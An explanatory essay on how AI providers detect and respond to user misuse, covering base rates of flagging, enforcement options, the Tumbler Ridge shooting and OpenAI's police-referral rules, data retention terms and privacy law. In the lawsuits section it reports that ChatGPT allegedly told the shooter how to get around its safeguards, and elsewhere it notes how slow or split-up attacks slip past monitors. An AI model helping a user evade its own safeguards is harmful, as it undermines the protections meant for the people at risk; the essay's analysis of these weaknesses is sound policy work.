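In this invented example, a provider has 1,000,000 accounts, of which 100 are malicious. Its monitor has 80% recall and a 1% false positive rate, so it flags 80 malicious accounts and 9,999 of the 999,900 innocent ones. A second review then keeps 90% of the true flags and 1% of the false ones.

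| | Malicious | Innocent | Malicious share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All accounts | 100 | 999,900 | 0.01% |
| Flagged by the monitor | 80 | 9,999 | 0.8% |
| Kept by the second review | 72 | about 100 | 42% |

A provider that banned everyone the monitor flagged would ban about 125 innocent customers for each attacker. Even if it banned only the accounts still flagged after the second review, it would ban more innocent customers than attackers. But the second review does save staff a lot of time. At half an hour per account, they would need about 5,000 hours to examine all 10,079 flagged accounts and 86 hours to examine the 172 that remain after the second review.

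The 42% figure depends on the second review clearing nearly all of the innocent accounts that the monitor flags. This is optimistic, because the two stages are likely to make the same mistakes about people such as security testers, toxicologists and crime writers. Suppose 1,000 of the 9,999 false flags are on such people's accounts, and the second review upholds half of these flags and 1% of the rest. That leaves 500 + 90 = 590 innocent accounts still flagged, and precision falls to 72/662, or about 11%.

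A second review therefore helps most when it uses evidence that the monitor didn't have, such as a contract for a security test.

The provider can also set a stricter threshold for the monitor. If this lowered recall to 50% and the false positive rate to 0.1%, and the second review worked as in the table, 45 attackers and 10 innocent customers would still be flagged after the review. Precision would rise to 82%. The provider would flag 90 fewer innocent customers but miss 27 more attackers. Whether that is better depends on what the provider does to the people it flags.

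Let *p* be the probability that a flagged account is malicious, *B* the harm that a response prevents if it is, and *C* the harm that the response does if it isn't. The response is worthwhile when

*p* × *B* > (1 − *p*) × *C*

For the accounts that the monitor flags, *B* has to be at least 125 times *C*. After the second review, *B* only has to be at least 1.4 times *C*. An extra check that takes an honest customer a few seconds could easily meet the 125-times requirement, but a ban usually would not. A ban also has less benefit if the attacker can open a new account the next day.

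A provider also needs a minimum standard of evidence for severe responses, because the formula can mislead when the feared harm is enormous. If *B* is a pandemic, even a tiny probability seems to justify a severe response against thousands of innocent people, and nobody can estimate such small probabilities reliably.

### From refusal to the police

Providers have many options between doing nothing and calling the police. The table lists them roughly from mild to severe, with the evidence that would reasonably justify each.

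| Response | Evidence needed | Cost of a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse the request | The request or the answer looks harmful | An honest user loses one answer |
| Route to a weaker model | The subject is sensitive, whoever is asking | The user gets worse help |
| Slow the account down | Unusual volume or speed | Legitimate work finishes late |
| Ask for identity | Signs of resale, a false location or a return after a ban | People without accepted documents lose access |
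| Suspend the account | Repeated warning signs, or one urgent sign | Work stops until someone reviews the case |
| Ban the account | A violation that a reviewer has confirmed | A customer loses the service, perhaps for good |
| Share with other companies | A confirmed violation and details that reliably identify the operation | An innocent person may lose several services without learning why |
| Tell the police | Signs that someone may be seriously hurt | An innocent person may face a police visit or an investigation |

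The order is not strict. A customer who can't pass an identity check would have preferred a week's suspension.

Routing requests to a weaker model is useful when a provider can tell that a subject is dangerous but not whether the user intends harm. One of Anthropic's biology cases illustrates the effect of a similar limit. A researcher in an unsupported country exchanged thousands of messages with Claude while planning experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals. Classifiers blocked this work on the stronger models, so the researcher used only Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, two of the weakest. Anthropic estimates that these models provided mainly clerical help with data analysis and study design. However, Anthropic was assessing its own safeguards. The same limit would also have kept a scientist preparing for a natural outbreak from using the stronger models for this work.

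A suspension gives the provider time to investigate and is easy to reverse. ChatGPT will be able to end conversations in which a user seems to be fixating on violence, and OpenAI may temporarily pause an account after several such conversations, according to Reuters' *OpenAI To Limit Weapons Information For Teens on ChatGPT in Violence-Prevention Push* (2026). But suspending an agent's account may also interrupt a job halfway through, such as moving a company's database. Blocking only the risky tool could do less damage.

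When OpenAI bans an account, it says it may also ban the user's other accounts and try to prevent new ones (*Our commitment to community safety*, 2026). Such measures make a correct ban more effective, but they also increase the harm from a mistaken one.

Companies have reason to share information because attackers use several services. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that threat activity is seldom limited to one platform and sometimes involves several AI models. But a company can share details of an operation without naming a person. In the dating-app case, Anthropic published website names and server addresses that it believed the operators controlled. It gave the identities behind the app-store listings only to Apple and Google, which could check them against their own records. Wrongly naming a person does much more harm than wrongly listing a server address, especially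 if other companies ban people without investigating for themselves.

### Two toxin projects

Knowing exactly what a user is doing may not reveal why, as two cases of toxin research in Anthropic's September report show.

The first researcher used Claude to build an atlas of peptides (short chains of amino acids) from the venom of many animals, then developed software to design improved versions. The stated goal was to find painkillers, antidepressants and other medicines. But the atlas also included starting points for molecules that cause paralysis, derived from export-controlled toxins.

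Some of the context was worrying. The work was part of a state-supported programme in a place where international assessments had raised concerns about this class of toxins. The researcher also cited articles on the dual-use risks of protein design and so was aware of the danger, but a responsible scientist would cite them too.

The second researcher redesigned several toxins by computer for a national research programme, again mostly with medical aims. The work also covered a protein from a virus that causes haemorrhagic fever. When Claude helped write the quarterly progress reports, the researcher told it to describe the bacterial toxin and the viral protein only vaguely. Someone hiding weapons work would do this, but someone protecting an unpublished discovery might too.

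Anthropic's classifier let most of this work through by design. It is meant to keep novices from getting the information they would need to make known biological weapons that could cause a catastrophe, but these users were experts working on new compounds. A classifier strict enough to stop them would also block drug research that uses the same methods.

Even honest answers from the researchers about their purpose might not have settled the matter. Anthropic points to Biopreparat, a Soviet biological weapons programme with thousands of researchers, most of whom believed they were doing basic or defensive work. The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* reports that the company does not know whether anyone meant to turn virus research at a military institution into a weapon.

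Anthropic banned both toxin researchers in May 2026 for using Claude from unsupported countries, which it could establish without deciding what the toxins were for. When a violation is easy to prove, a provider can act on it while intent remains unclear. But a location rule would not help with an identical project in a supported country, where the provider would have to rely on something like trusted access. And if a provider bans someone under one rule because of an unstated suspicion, that person cannot address the suspicion in an appeal.

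### The Tumbler Ridge account

The dispute in the Tumbler Ridge case is mainly about what OpenAI did after detecting the shooter's ChatGPT account. In June 2025, months before the killings, the company's automated systems flagged the account for "furtherance of violent activities" (Associated Press, *Canada school shooter's ChatGPT account flagged months ago*, 2026). Staff reviewed the account, and OpenAI banned it. The company considered telling the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) but decided that the activity did not meet its threshold for a referral, which was an "imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others" (Geist, *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*, 2026).

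On 10 February 2026, the account's owner, then 18, killed her mother and younger brother at their home in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. She then killed five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school before killing herself, as The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) reports. About 25 other people were injured, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026).

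OpenAI contacted the RCMP after the shooting. Once the shooter's name was public, the company discovered that she had used a second ChatGPT account, which its system for detecting returning users had missed. O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, disclosed this in a letter to Canada's AI minister on 26 February.

Accounts differ on how close OpenAI came to calling the police. *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits* (McIntyre, 2026) reports the plaintiffs' claim that two employees who reviewed the account considered the threat credible and recommended contacting the Canadian authorities. *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, by Edelson, a law firm critical of the company, says that roughly a dozen employees reviewed the activity and that leaders overruled some who wanted to call the police. O'Leary writes that OpenAI did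 not identify "credible and imminent planning". These accounts may all be accurate, since an employee can find a threat credible without evidence that an attack is imminent.

The shooting came eight months after the ban. A rule that requires imminent danger will tend to miss people who act that much later. British Columbia asserts in its own lawsuit that "one telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the tragedy" (Owen, *B.C. sues OpenAI*, 2026). That is possible, but it depends on what the police would have found and what they could legally have done in June 2025. The province's chief coroner has ordered an inquest that will examine the role of AI, how the shooter got her weapons, and the availability of mental health care (JURIST, *British Columbia chief coroner orders inquest into Tumbler Ridge mass shooting*, 2026).

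### OpenAI's new referral rules

In her letter, O'Leary said that OpenAI had already loosened its criteria "several months ago" with help from experts in mental health, behaviour and law enforcement. A user no longer has to mention the target, means and timing of an attack before the company will consider a referral. She wrote that OpenAI would report the account if the company discovered it under the new rules. OpenAI also promised a direct contact for Canadian police, better detection of people who return after a ban, and regular reviews of the thresholds in its automated systems.

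Global News asked exactly when the new criteria had taken effect, but OpenAI did not answer similar questions the day before it released the letter. The date matters because, if the change came before February, OpenAI could have applied the new criteria to accounts it had already banned. A provider that loosens its rules only for new flags leaves its earlier decisions in place, including those that prompted the change.

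Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, asked OpenAI in March to reassess every message it had flagged in the past year for possible referral to the RCMP, according to *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons* (Osman, 2026). Solomon said the company would review these cases, but OpenAI did not specifically confirm this to BetaKit.

By April, OpenAI was describing a process in which automated systems flag an account and trained reviewers look at the conversation and the user's behaviour over time. The reviewers can dismiss the flag, ban the user or pass the case on. A limited number of serious cases go to a deeper investigation that uses structured criteria, and OpenAI notifies the police if it finds an "imminent and credible" risk to others. OpenAI has kept that wording but now accepts less explicit evidence of such a risk.

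The company can also respond without involving the police. If its systems and reviewers detect possible acute distress in a teenager whose account is linked to a parent's, it may notify the parent without showing the conversation. In April, it was preparing a similar feature for adults, who could name a trusted contact in advance. These measures may help someone in a crisis, but a person planning violence has little reason to name a contact.

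### The lawsuits

British Columbia, the local school district, survivors of the Tumbler Ridge shooting and victims' families have filed 41 lawsuits in the United States against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. Witnesses filed 30 of the suits around the start of September. The province's premier, David Eby, blamed OpenAI for these 30 because it had walked away from mediation, according to The Canadian Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026).

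The central legal question is whether OpenAI had a duty to warn anyone. Mark Stacey, whose wife died at the school, relies on a California case that requires psychotherapists to protect people whom their patients threaten. He argues that ChatGPT played a similar role for some users, including the shooter. OpenAI replied in November that neither the company nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist. It also argues that the First Amendment's guarantee of free speech protects conversations with chatbots. It has asked the judge to dismiss all the cases, and no court has yet ruled on whether it owed such a duty.

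Altman apologised to the town in the spring for not alerting the police. The lawsuits are about that decision and also about ChatGPT's answers. Some of the conversations involved advice on making explosives or other weapons, and according to The Canadian Press, *Mother Jones* reported that the chatbot told the shooter how to get around its safeguards. If those reports are accurate, the monitor that flagged the account worked better than the model's training to refuse harmful requests.

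On 3 December, the judge rejected OpenAI's request to keep all the chat logs secret and ordered their release on 8 December, except for the parts about weapons and explosives. The logs may show how clear the warning signs were in June 2025, and how much of the worrying activity happened on the second account. In Canada, OpenAI is challenging an order to give the provincial privacy commissioner documents about the case, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026).

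### How readily a provider should call the police

A strong argument for a lower threshold is that the police can learn things a provider can't. They may know that a person owns guns or that a school has already reported a threat, so a conversation that gives a provider only a weak suspicion could be important to the police. People planning violence also have no reason to tell a chatbot when and where they will act. And a ban without a referral leaves them free to carry on with a new account, as the shooter did.

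The main argument for a higher threshold is that most of the extra referrals under a lower one would be of harmless people. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a strict rule refers 15 people planning attacks and 500 who are not, while a looser rule refers 25 and 5,000. The looser rule finds ten more attackers but sends the police to 4,500 more innocent people, or 450 for each additional attacker. If the police can stop only one in five of those additional attackers, that is 2,250 innocent people for each additional attack prevented.

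Many people would accept 450 short conversations with a police officer to stop a school shooting, but far fewer would accept 450 armed raids. OpenAI has argued that frequent referrals could distress young people if officers turned up unannounced, according to Edelson's account of a statement to the *Globe and Mail*. People who are afraid of being reported may also stop talking about violent thoughts, and then nobody can direct them to help. Because providers operate in many countries, a duty to report talk of violence could also expose government critics to the police forces they fear.

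OpenAI's original requirement that danger be imminent seems too strict, because someone can have a real plan for an attack that is months away. The case for relaxing that requirement is much stronger than the case for reporting every disturbing conversation. A provider could reasonably refer someone to the police when there are specific signs of intent and the possible harm is grave, even if no date is known. It should send the relevant evidence and explain how uncertain it is about the threat, so that the police can start by checking their own records.

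Companies currently make most of these decisions themselves. The Logic reported that Canadian ministers threatened to legislate if OpenAI did not change its practices. Eby called for federal rules on when AI companies must contact the police, which would give every company the same threshold. But if the law punished companies for missing attackers and not for needless referrals, they would probably report far too many people. Geist argues for more transparency instead of more reporting to the police. Transparency would let outsiders check how companies apply their thresholds, but it would not by itself identify future attackers.

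Police can also approach a provider about someone they already suspect. Under its policy on government requests, OpenAI (2026) discloses user data if the request is legally valid, or if the company believes in good faith that there is an emergency involving a danger of death or serious injury.

### Appeals and published figures

A customer who appeals can provide evidence that the monitor never had. A security tester can show a contract, and a company can prove that someone stole its key. To do so, the customer has to know roughly what they are accused of. Providers are understandably reluctant to explain how they detect misuse, but they could say which rule was allegedly broken, and over what period, without revealing the signals they used.

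OpenAI reviews appeals of its enforcement decisions, but its April description of the process doesn't include how many people appeal or how often they succeed. OpenAI also has no way to unblock an individual safety identifier, so even a successful appeal might not restore that user's access. People whom a company reports to the police may never learn of the report, so they may have no chance to appeal.

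The share of bans reversed on appeal can understate the share that were mistakes. Suppose a provider bans 10,000 accounts, 1,000 of them by mistake. Half of the innocent customers appeal, and so do 5% of the 9,000 attackers, which makes 500 appeals from innocent customers and 450 from attackers. If reviewers reverse 80% of the mistaken bans and 10% of the correct bans that are appealed, they restore 400 innocent customers and 45 attackers. The provider could then report that it reversed about 4.5% of its bans, although 10% were mistakes and 600 innocent customers are still banned.

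Published figures on referrals are also hard to interpret. OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026, or at least two a day, from a service with hundreds of millions of users. Rijo (2026) points out in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that the company gave no baseline for comparison. Without figures for earlier quarters, outsiders can't tell how much the looser criteria changed the number of referrals. They would also need to know how many of the people referred turned out to be dangerous.

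OpenAI plans to publish a Community Safety Report in 2027, according to *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026). The most useful addition to it would be an estimate of OpenAI's error rate that doesn't depend on who appeals. OpenAI could have reviewers who weren't involved in the original decisions re-examine random samples of bans and dismissed flags. This would show how many innocent people OpenAI bans and how many dangerous people its staff clear.

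## What monitoring costs in privacy and how to limit it

A company can re-examine its bans and dismissed flags only if it keeps the conversations and lets someone read them. Most ways of detecting patterns also require this, and most of the people whose conversations are kept are innocent. If 100 of a provider's 1,000,000 accounts are malicious, as in the earlier example, 99.99% of the stored histories belong to other people. Those histories may contain medical questions, unreleased software or letters to a divorce lawyer.

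Anthropic argues in *Data retention practices for Covered Models* that it needs such a store because some attacks, like hundreds of slightly reworded jailbreak attempts, are visible only across many requests.

The wider the unit that a provider observes, the more it has to keep:

| Unit | What the provider keeps | What a leak would expose |
|---|---|---|
| Message | Nothing after the check | Nothing from earlier requests |
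| Conversation | The transcript, or results computed from it, while the user may continue | One task |
| Account | Weeks of requests, or a summary or inventory of them | A person's work, habits and worries |
| Group of accounts | Comparable records for many customers, often with payment and network data | Many people's requests, and which people the provider thinks are connected |

A provider can store embeddings instead of text, as *TwinGate* does, but this gives limited privacy because the text can sometimes be reconstructed. In *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (2023), Morris and colleagues reconstructed 92% of 32-token passages exactly from their embeddings. Their method needs access to the model that produced the embeddings and works less well on longer passages. A provider should still protect stored embeddings as carefully as the requests.

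### Storage terms for business customers

The table compares the ordinary terms in Anthropic's *API and data retention*, OpenAI's guide to its data controls, Google Cloud's *Google models not designated as "Google Frontier Models" or "Advanced AI"*, and Microsoft's data terms for Foundry, which sells access to models from OpenAI and other companies.

| Service | Stored to detect misuse | How a customer can reduce it |
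|---|---|---|
| Anthropic API | No conversation content by default; 30 days under the "standard" retention setting | Arrange zero data retention |
| OpenAI API | Requests, answers and classifier results, for up to 30 days | Apply for zero data retention or modified abuse monitoring |
| Google Cloud | Prompts that a classifier finds suspicious, for up to 90 days | Sign a master agreement, which exempts the customer by default |
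| Microsoft Foundry | A sample of prompts and answers after signs of abuse | Apply for modified abuse monitoring |

Google has a different rule for the Gemini API, its service for developers. Google keeps prompts, context and answers for 55 days, according to its *Abuse monitoring*. Microsoft's data terms don't specify a number of days, but *Azure OpenAI Data Retention Privacy 2025*, by Microsoft employee Singh (2025), puts the limit at 30.

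Microsoft gives the most detail about who can read stored requests. Its reviewers can open only material that the monitoring system has flagged or that belongs to a suspicious pattern. After a manager approves access for a limited time, they use secured computers to look up individual requests by number. If the customer's model runs in the European Economic Area, the reviewers work there too.

Customers with modified abuse monitoring avoid the storage and the human review, although automated checks may still run on their requests. Microsoft warns that detection may be less accurate for these customers. If the automated checks find signs of severe or repeated abuse, Microsoft may ask the customer to accept human review again or risk losing access.

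Zero data retention ends routine storage, but it has exceptions. Anthropic may keep requests and answers for up to two years when its automated systems flag a session. OpenAI keeps images that its classifier identifies as possible child sexual abuse material for staff to review.

Agents also fall outside these arrangements more often than simple chatbots do, because they need storage to continue a task. Anthropic's hosted agent service keeps session transcripts until the customer deletes them, and its code execution tool can keep data for 30 days. Neither qualifies for zero data retention, so a company with such an arrangement can lose part of its protection by turning on a feature.

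A monitor can still assess a whole conversation under zero data retention, because the customer's software usually resends the earlier messages with each request. But the provider loses the ability to compare separate conversations and accounts. The reseller platform for virologists used zero data retention, which hid the content from Anthropic.

### Stricter terms for the most capable models

In June 2026, Anthropic began requiring 30 days of storage for conversations with what it calls covered models. Anthropic's *Covered Models* lists six, the Fable and Mythos models from version 5 to 5.2. The rule mainly affected business customers with zero data retention, since Anthropic already stored conversations from its consumer plans. These customers can turn on storage in one workspace and keep zero data retention in the others.

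By default, no Anthropic employee can read the stored conversations. A small group of approved reviewers can open them through a controlled procedure, for example after an automated flag. A tamper-proof log records each time they do. Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days unless its systems have flagged it or the law requires the company to keep it.

OpenAI decides for each customer whether to withdraw zero data retention. It can do so for particular models after giving the customer written notice, and it replaces it with one of two arrangements. Under Private Retention, OpenAI keeps encrypted logs that only programs examine, unless the law requires human review. Under Safety Retention, which OpenAI reserves for investigating or preventing severe risks, its staff may read the content that classifiers flag.

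Google Cloud logs all prompts and answers for up to 30 days when customers use the Fable and Mythos models or OpenAI's GPT Astra, Sol, Terra and Luna. Approved projects can get an exemption if the model's developer agrees. Google also applies the rule to recent Claude Opus and Sonnet models when customers use them within Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program.

Google keeps the logs for its own Gemini 4 Argon (Cyber Permissive) inside the customer's cloud environment. Customers with a master agreement are exempt from human review there as well.

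Customers who buy Claude through another company need to read both companies' terms. Anthropic says that data from covered models on Google's platform stays in Google's cloud. But Google says that customers who want Fable 5 or Mythos 5 must allow it to share the data with Anthropic for abuse monitoring.

### Leaving the records with the customer

Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which began rolling out in autumn 2026, separates storage from detection. The customer keeps the activity records in its own cloud account, encrypted with its own keys. Anthropic's automated systems analyse a rolling window of this traffic for signs of serious misuse, such as attempts to develop cyberweapons or the use of stolen credentials. The system sends flags to the customer, whose staff investigate them.

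OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes a similar system, Private Safety Processing. The customer receives the full alert, while OpenAI learns only its category and severity, which it uses to decide whether to act against the account. To appeal, a customer can choose to show OpenAI the content. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasted this plan with Anthropic's 30-day rule, but Anthropic's newer design has made the two companies' approaches much more similar.

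These systems work well for cases of stolen keys, because the customer's own security team can check whether a colleague sent a suspicious request. The team may also be cleared to read confidential client material that the provider's reviewers should not see.

The systems work badly if the customer is the attacker. A reseller relay that received its own alerts could ignore them, or use them to learn which requests to disguise. OpenAI's severity signal reduces this problem because OpenAI can still act against the account, but it would have to do so without reading the evidence. Both companies offer the arrangements only to customers they have found eligible, so vetting customers becomes part of the detection system.

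Linking customers is also harder when two companies hold their records under different keys. A monitor needs some way to compare those records, and neither announcement explains how it would do so. Customers under Anthropic's system also can't run sessions on the company's hosted agent service or submit new work to its service for large batches of requests.

One way to compare records without exchanging readable text is to use shingles, which are short overlapping runs of words. Google says it creates "anonymized shingles" from the logs of its frontier models, though it doesn't describe the method in detail. In the usual method, a program turns each shingle into a code and measures how many codes two texts share:

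similarity = (codes found in both texts) / (codes found in either text)

A 100-word prompt contains 96 runs of five words. Changing one word in the middle changes five of them, so the two versions share 91 of 101 distinct runs, a similarity of about 90%. This measure would help detect distillation campaigns that repeat a fixed instruction, and jailbreaks that change a few words at a time. It would fail on the pieces of a decomposition attack, which may have no five-word run in common. The codes also aren't perfectly anonymous, because someone who guesses a phrase can compute its code and look for a match.

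### How Clio hides individuals

Clio, Anthropic's tool for grouping similar conversations, tries to show what large numbers of people are doing without letting staff read what any one of them wrote. Tamkin and colleagues described it in *Clio* (2024). It processes conversations in several stages:

1. A language model reads each conversation and extracts features, such as the language and a short description of the task. Its instructions tell it to leave out names and other private details.
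2. A smaller model turns the task descriptions into embeddings, and a program sorts these into clusters.
3. A language model reads a sample of the descriptions in each cluster and writes a title and summary, again without private details.
4. The program discards clusters with too few conversations or too few distinct accounts.
5. Another model audits the remaining summaries and removes any that could still identify someone.

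The program then arranges the clusters by subject so that an analyst can move from a broad heading, such as programming, to a narrower one. Discarding small groups matters because a summary can identify someone without naming them. If only one person is asking about a lawsuit between two particular companies, the subject alone may identify that person.

The researchers tested Clio on nearly 20,000 artificial conversations whose topics they knew. Clio reconstructed the mix of topics with 94% accuracy, compared with 5% for random guessing. They also used a language model to check for private information at each stage, and it found almost none in the final summaries. The results are encouraging, but artificial conversations are probably tidier than real ones, and the auditing model may miss the same identifying details as the model that wrote the summaries.

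Anthropic has also used Clio to find a network of accounts that were producing search-engine spam with similar prompts, although no single conversation broke the rules. Clio showed, too, that Anthropic's classifiers had flagged harmless conversations about combat in the game Dungeons & Dragons.

Clio's minimum group size hides rare misuse as well as unusual honest customers. If Clio dropped every cluster with fewer than 50 accounts (a hypothetical limit), the 29 accounts that produced fake news about Bangladesh would never appear as a group of their own. A decomposition attack with seven pieces would be even less visible. Clio is therefore better at finding common kinds of misuse than a single dangerous user.

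Anthropic also has to know who is in a cluster to act on what it finds. When it runs Clio for safety purposes, it lets a small number of authorised staff trace results back to accounts, which removes much of the protection the summaries provide. The provider has to keep a link between each cluster and its members, and a court or a thief could also use that link.

A provider can limit the harm to privacy by giving researchers and investigators different versions of the monitoring system. Researchers studying how people use a model would see only anonymous clusters of usage. Investigators could request the accounts behind one cluster after explaining why it suggests misuse.

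### Other limits and what they weaken

| Limit | Main benefit | Detection that it weakens |
|---|---|---|
| Early deletion, with longer storage for flags | Less old data to steal or demand | Slow campaigns whose early steps look harmless |
| Monitoring on the user's device | The provider receives fewer records | Comparison of accounts |
| Encrypted processing | Staff can't read the content | Human investigation |
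| Access logs | Staff who browse without reason leave a trace | Hardly any |
| Separated duties | No employee sees both a name and the content | Linking accounts by hand |
| Outside audit | Someone else checks that the provider follows its rules | Hardly any |

Deleting data early is the simplest way to protect people, because deleted data cannot leak. But it can make slow attacks harder to detect. If an attacker sends one of seven subtasks every ten days, the attack takes 60 days, and a 30-day store never holds more than three or four of the subtasks. Keeping flagged content for two years helps only if a monitor flagged the early subtasks, and it probably would not have flagged them if the attacker had made them look harmless.

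Monitoring on the user's device has limited use for large models because the request has to reach the provider's computers anyway for the model to answer it. The user also controls the device and may be able to switch the monitor off. On-device checks make more sense for an agent's local actions, such as opening files, which an employer may want to monitor without sending the files elsewhere.

Encrypted processing usually means confidential computing, in which the monitor runs in a sealed part of a processor that the machine's operator can't read. With remote attestation, the customer can check which program is running there before sending any data. Tetali, who leads OpenAI's work on privacy infrastructure, argues in *Improving Safety with Privacy* that such guarantees are stronger than a written policy. Tetali also lists appeals, incidents and software updates among the unsolved problems.

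Updating the monitor makes this difficult. When attackers find a new jailbreak, the provider wants to change its monitor within hours. But a customer who relies on attestation needs to know that the new version doesn't secretly copy the content, which may require outside experts to inspect it first. The monitor's mistakes are also harder to find if the provider's staff can't read the conversations it flags.

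Access logs barely interfere with detection, so there is hardly any reason not to keep them. When customers manage their own encryption keys, the cloud company's audit log records every operation that Anthropic performs with a customer's key. The customer still has to check the log, and its entries may not show which sentences a person read or why.

Separating duties can slow an investigation. Microsoft's reviewers retrieve individual requests by number, which discourages browsing but makes it harder to pursue a suspicion. Anthropic's search through 30 days of activity linked to institutions of hostile states needed much broader access. A provider could allow such searches only when two people from different teams approve the question in advance.

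Outside auditors can check whether deletion works and whether each human review had a valid reason. They can do this without reading many real conversations. To check deletion, an auditor could plant test conversations, wait 30 days and then look for copies in the provider's systems, including its backups.

### What the law allows

American law places few direct limits on a company that monitors its own service. The Fourth Amendment restricts searches by the government, and the privacy laws that apply to businesses are mostly narrow. The Federal Trade Commission can act against a company that breaks its promises about deletion, and special rules cover health data. California gives residents the right to have their personal data deleted, except for data that a business needs for security.

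The Stored Communications Act of 1986 limits when email and storage companies may hand over their customers' content. Companies may do so voluntarily in some cases, such as an emergency involving a danger of death or serious injury. The police generally need a warrant to demand that content. Congress wrote the law long before people held private conversations with a company's chatbot, and it applies less clearly to those conversations than to email.

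American providers must by law report apparent child sexual abuse material once they know of it. OpenAI cites this duty as its reason for keeping flagged images even under zero data retention.

In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires a company to have a legal basis for processing personal data, to state the purpose, and to keep no more than that purpose requires. For misuse monitoring, the legal basis would usually be the company's "legitimate interests", which the company must weigh against the user's rights. The regulation's introduction gives fraud prevention as an example of a legitimate interest.

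That balance is easiest to defend for a short-lived log of business requests and harder to defend for a long record of someone's private conversations. Such conversations reveal health, religion, politics and sexuality, and the GDPR requires an additional justification for processing that information. A monitor can't avoid collecting it, because it has to read a request to determine what the request is about.

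The GDPR also restricts decisions that a computer makes alone if they have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. In 2023, the EU's Court of Justice applied this rule to a credit score that lenders relied on heavily. By analogy, a company might break the rule if it used a suspicion score to propose bans and its reviewers approved nearly all of them. Whether losing an AI account is serious enough would depend on the person, but it might be for a freelance programmer.

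The GDPR still applies to records without names if the company can connect them to people, so it would cover the version of Clio that lets staff trace clusters to accounts. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks. That gives them a reason to monitor, but they must still limit the data.

### The 2025 order to keep ChatGPT logs

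A lawsuit in New York showed how quickly stored conversations can be put to a new use. *The New York Times* and other publishers had sued OpenAI for copyright infringement and wanted evidence of ChatGPT's responses to users. On 13 May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve output logs that it would otherwise have deleted, including conversations that users had deleted.

The order did not cover customers with zero data retention, for whom OpenAI had nothing to preserve. For many others, OpenAI's usual promise to delete data within 30 days stopped applying because of a dispute they had no part in. OpenAI opposed the order, and its duty to keep new conversations ended on 26 September 2025.

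That November, the judge ordered OpenAI to give the publishers a sample of 20 million conversations after removing identifying details. A district judge upheld the order in January 2026, leaving OpenAI little chance of withholding the sample. Removing names and addresses helps, but people often describe their lives in enough detail for someone who knows them to recognise them.

The publishers had a legitimate reason to look for copied articles, but the users had not agreed to let their records be used as evidence in a copyright case. Logs that a provider keeps only to detect misuse carry the same risk, because the provider's contract with its customers doesn't bind a court. If the records are stored in the customer's cloud, a legal demand for them would go to the customer instead of the provider.

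### Civil-liberties objections

People may avoid lawful subjects if they think someone is watching. *Chilling Effects* (Penney, 2016) examined visits to 48 Wikipedia articles related to terrorism. Traffic fell after June 2013, when Edward Snowden revealed how widely the American government monitored the internet. The study concerns government surveillance, so it is indirect evidence about monitoring by AI companies, but a person might be just as reluctant to ask a chatbot about extremism.

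Providers say that programs do most of the monitoring and that staff seldom read conversations. This should reassure people who worry about curious employees, but it is less reassuring to people who fear a false flag or a police visit, because an automated system can cause both. If providers published the number of conversations staff open each year, users could judge how likely staff are to read theirs.

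Another objection is mission creep, in which a system built for one purpose gradually serves others. If a provider justifies storing data by the danger of biological weapons, the same data could later help it enforce commercial rules or help a government find protesters. Google and Anthropic promise not to train models on the stored business data without permission. These promises are valuable, but they don't cover every other use, and a company can revise its terms, as Anthropic did when it made storage a condition of using its best models.

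A monitor can't connect requests from different days without some record of the earlier ones, as Anthropic argues. But this doesn't establish that 30 days is the right period, and Anthropic has since accepted that it need not hold the records itself. Anthropic says in its September threat report that only one of the cases, a distillation campaign, involved a Fable or Mythos-class model. The other cases show why stored records help, but they involve models the new rule doesn't cover.

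Anthropic could test the period by rerunning its monitors on confirmed cases with seven, 14 and 30 days of history and counting how many they still catch. If seven days were enough to catch nearly all of them, the other 23 days would be hard to justify.

Errors fall hardest on people whose work resembles misuse, such as journalists and security researchers. A journalist investigating an extremist group may ask an agent to collect its propaganda. Even a reviewer who correctly clears the journalist can do harm by reading about a confidential source in the process.

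Human review does not always correct such errors. *The New York Times* reported in 2022 on a father in San Francisco who had photographed his young son's infection for a doctor. Google flagged the pictures as child abuse, closed his account and reported him. The police cleared him, but Google refused to restore the account. A similar mistake by an AI provider that stores more of a person's work could cause greater losses.

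Providers offer trusted access and appeals to people in this position, and large companies can have their own staff review the flags. A newspaper with a business contract may be able to encrypt its reporters' records with keys it controls, but a freelance reporter with an ordinary subscription can't, even though the freelancer's sources may need just as much protection.
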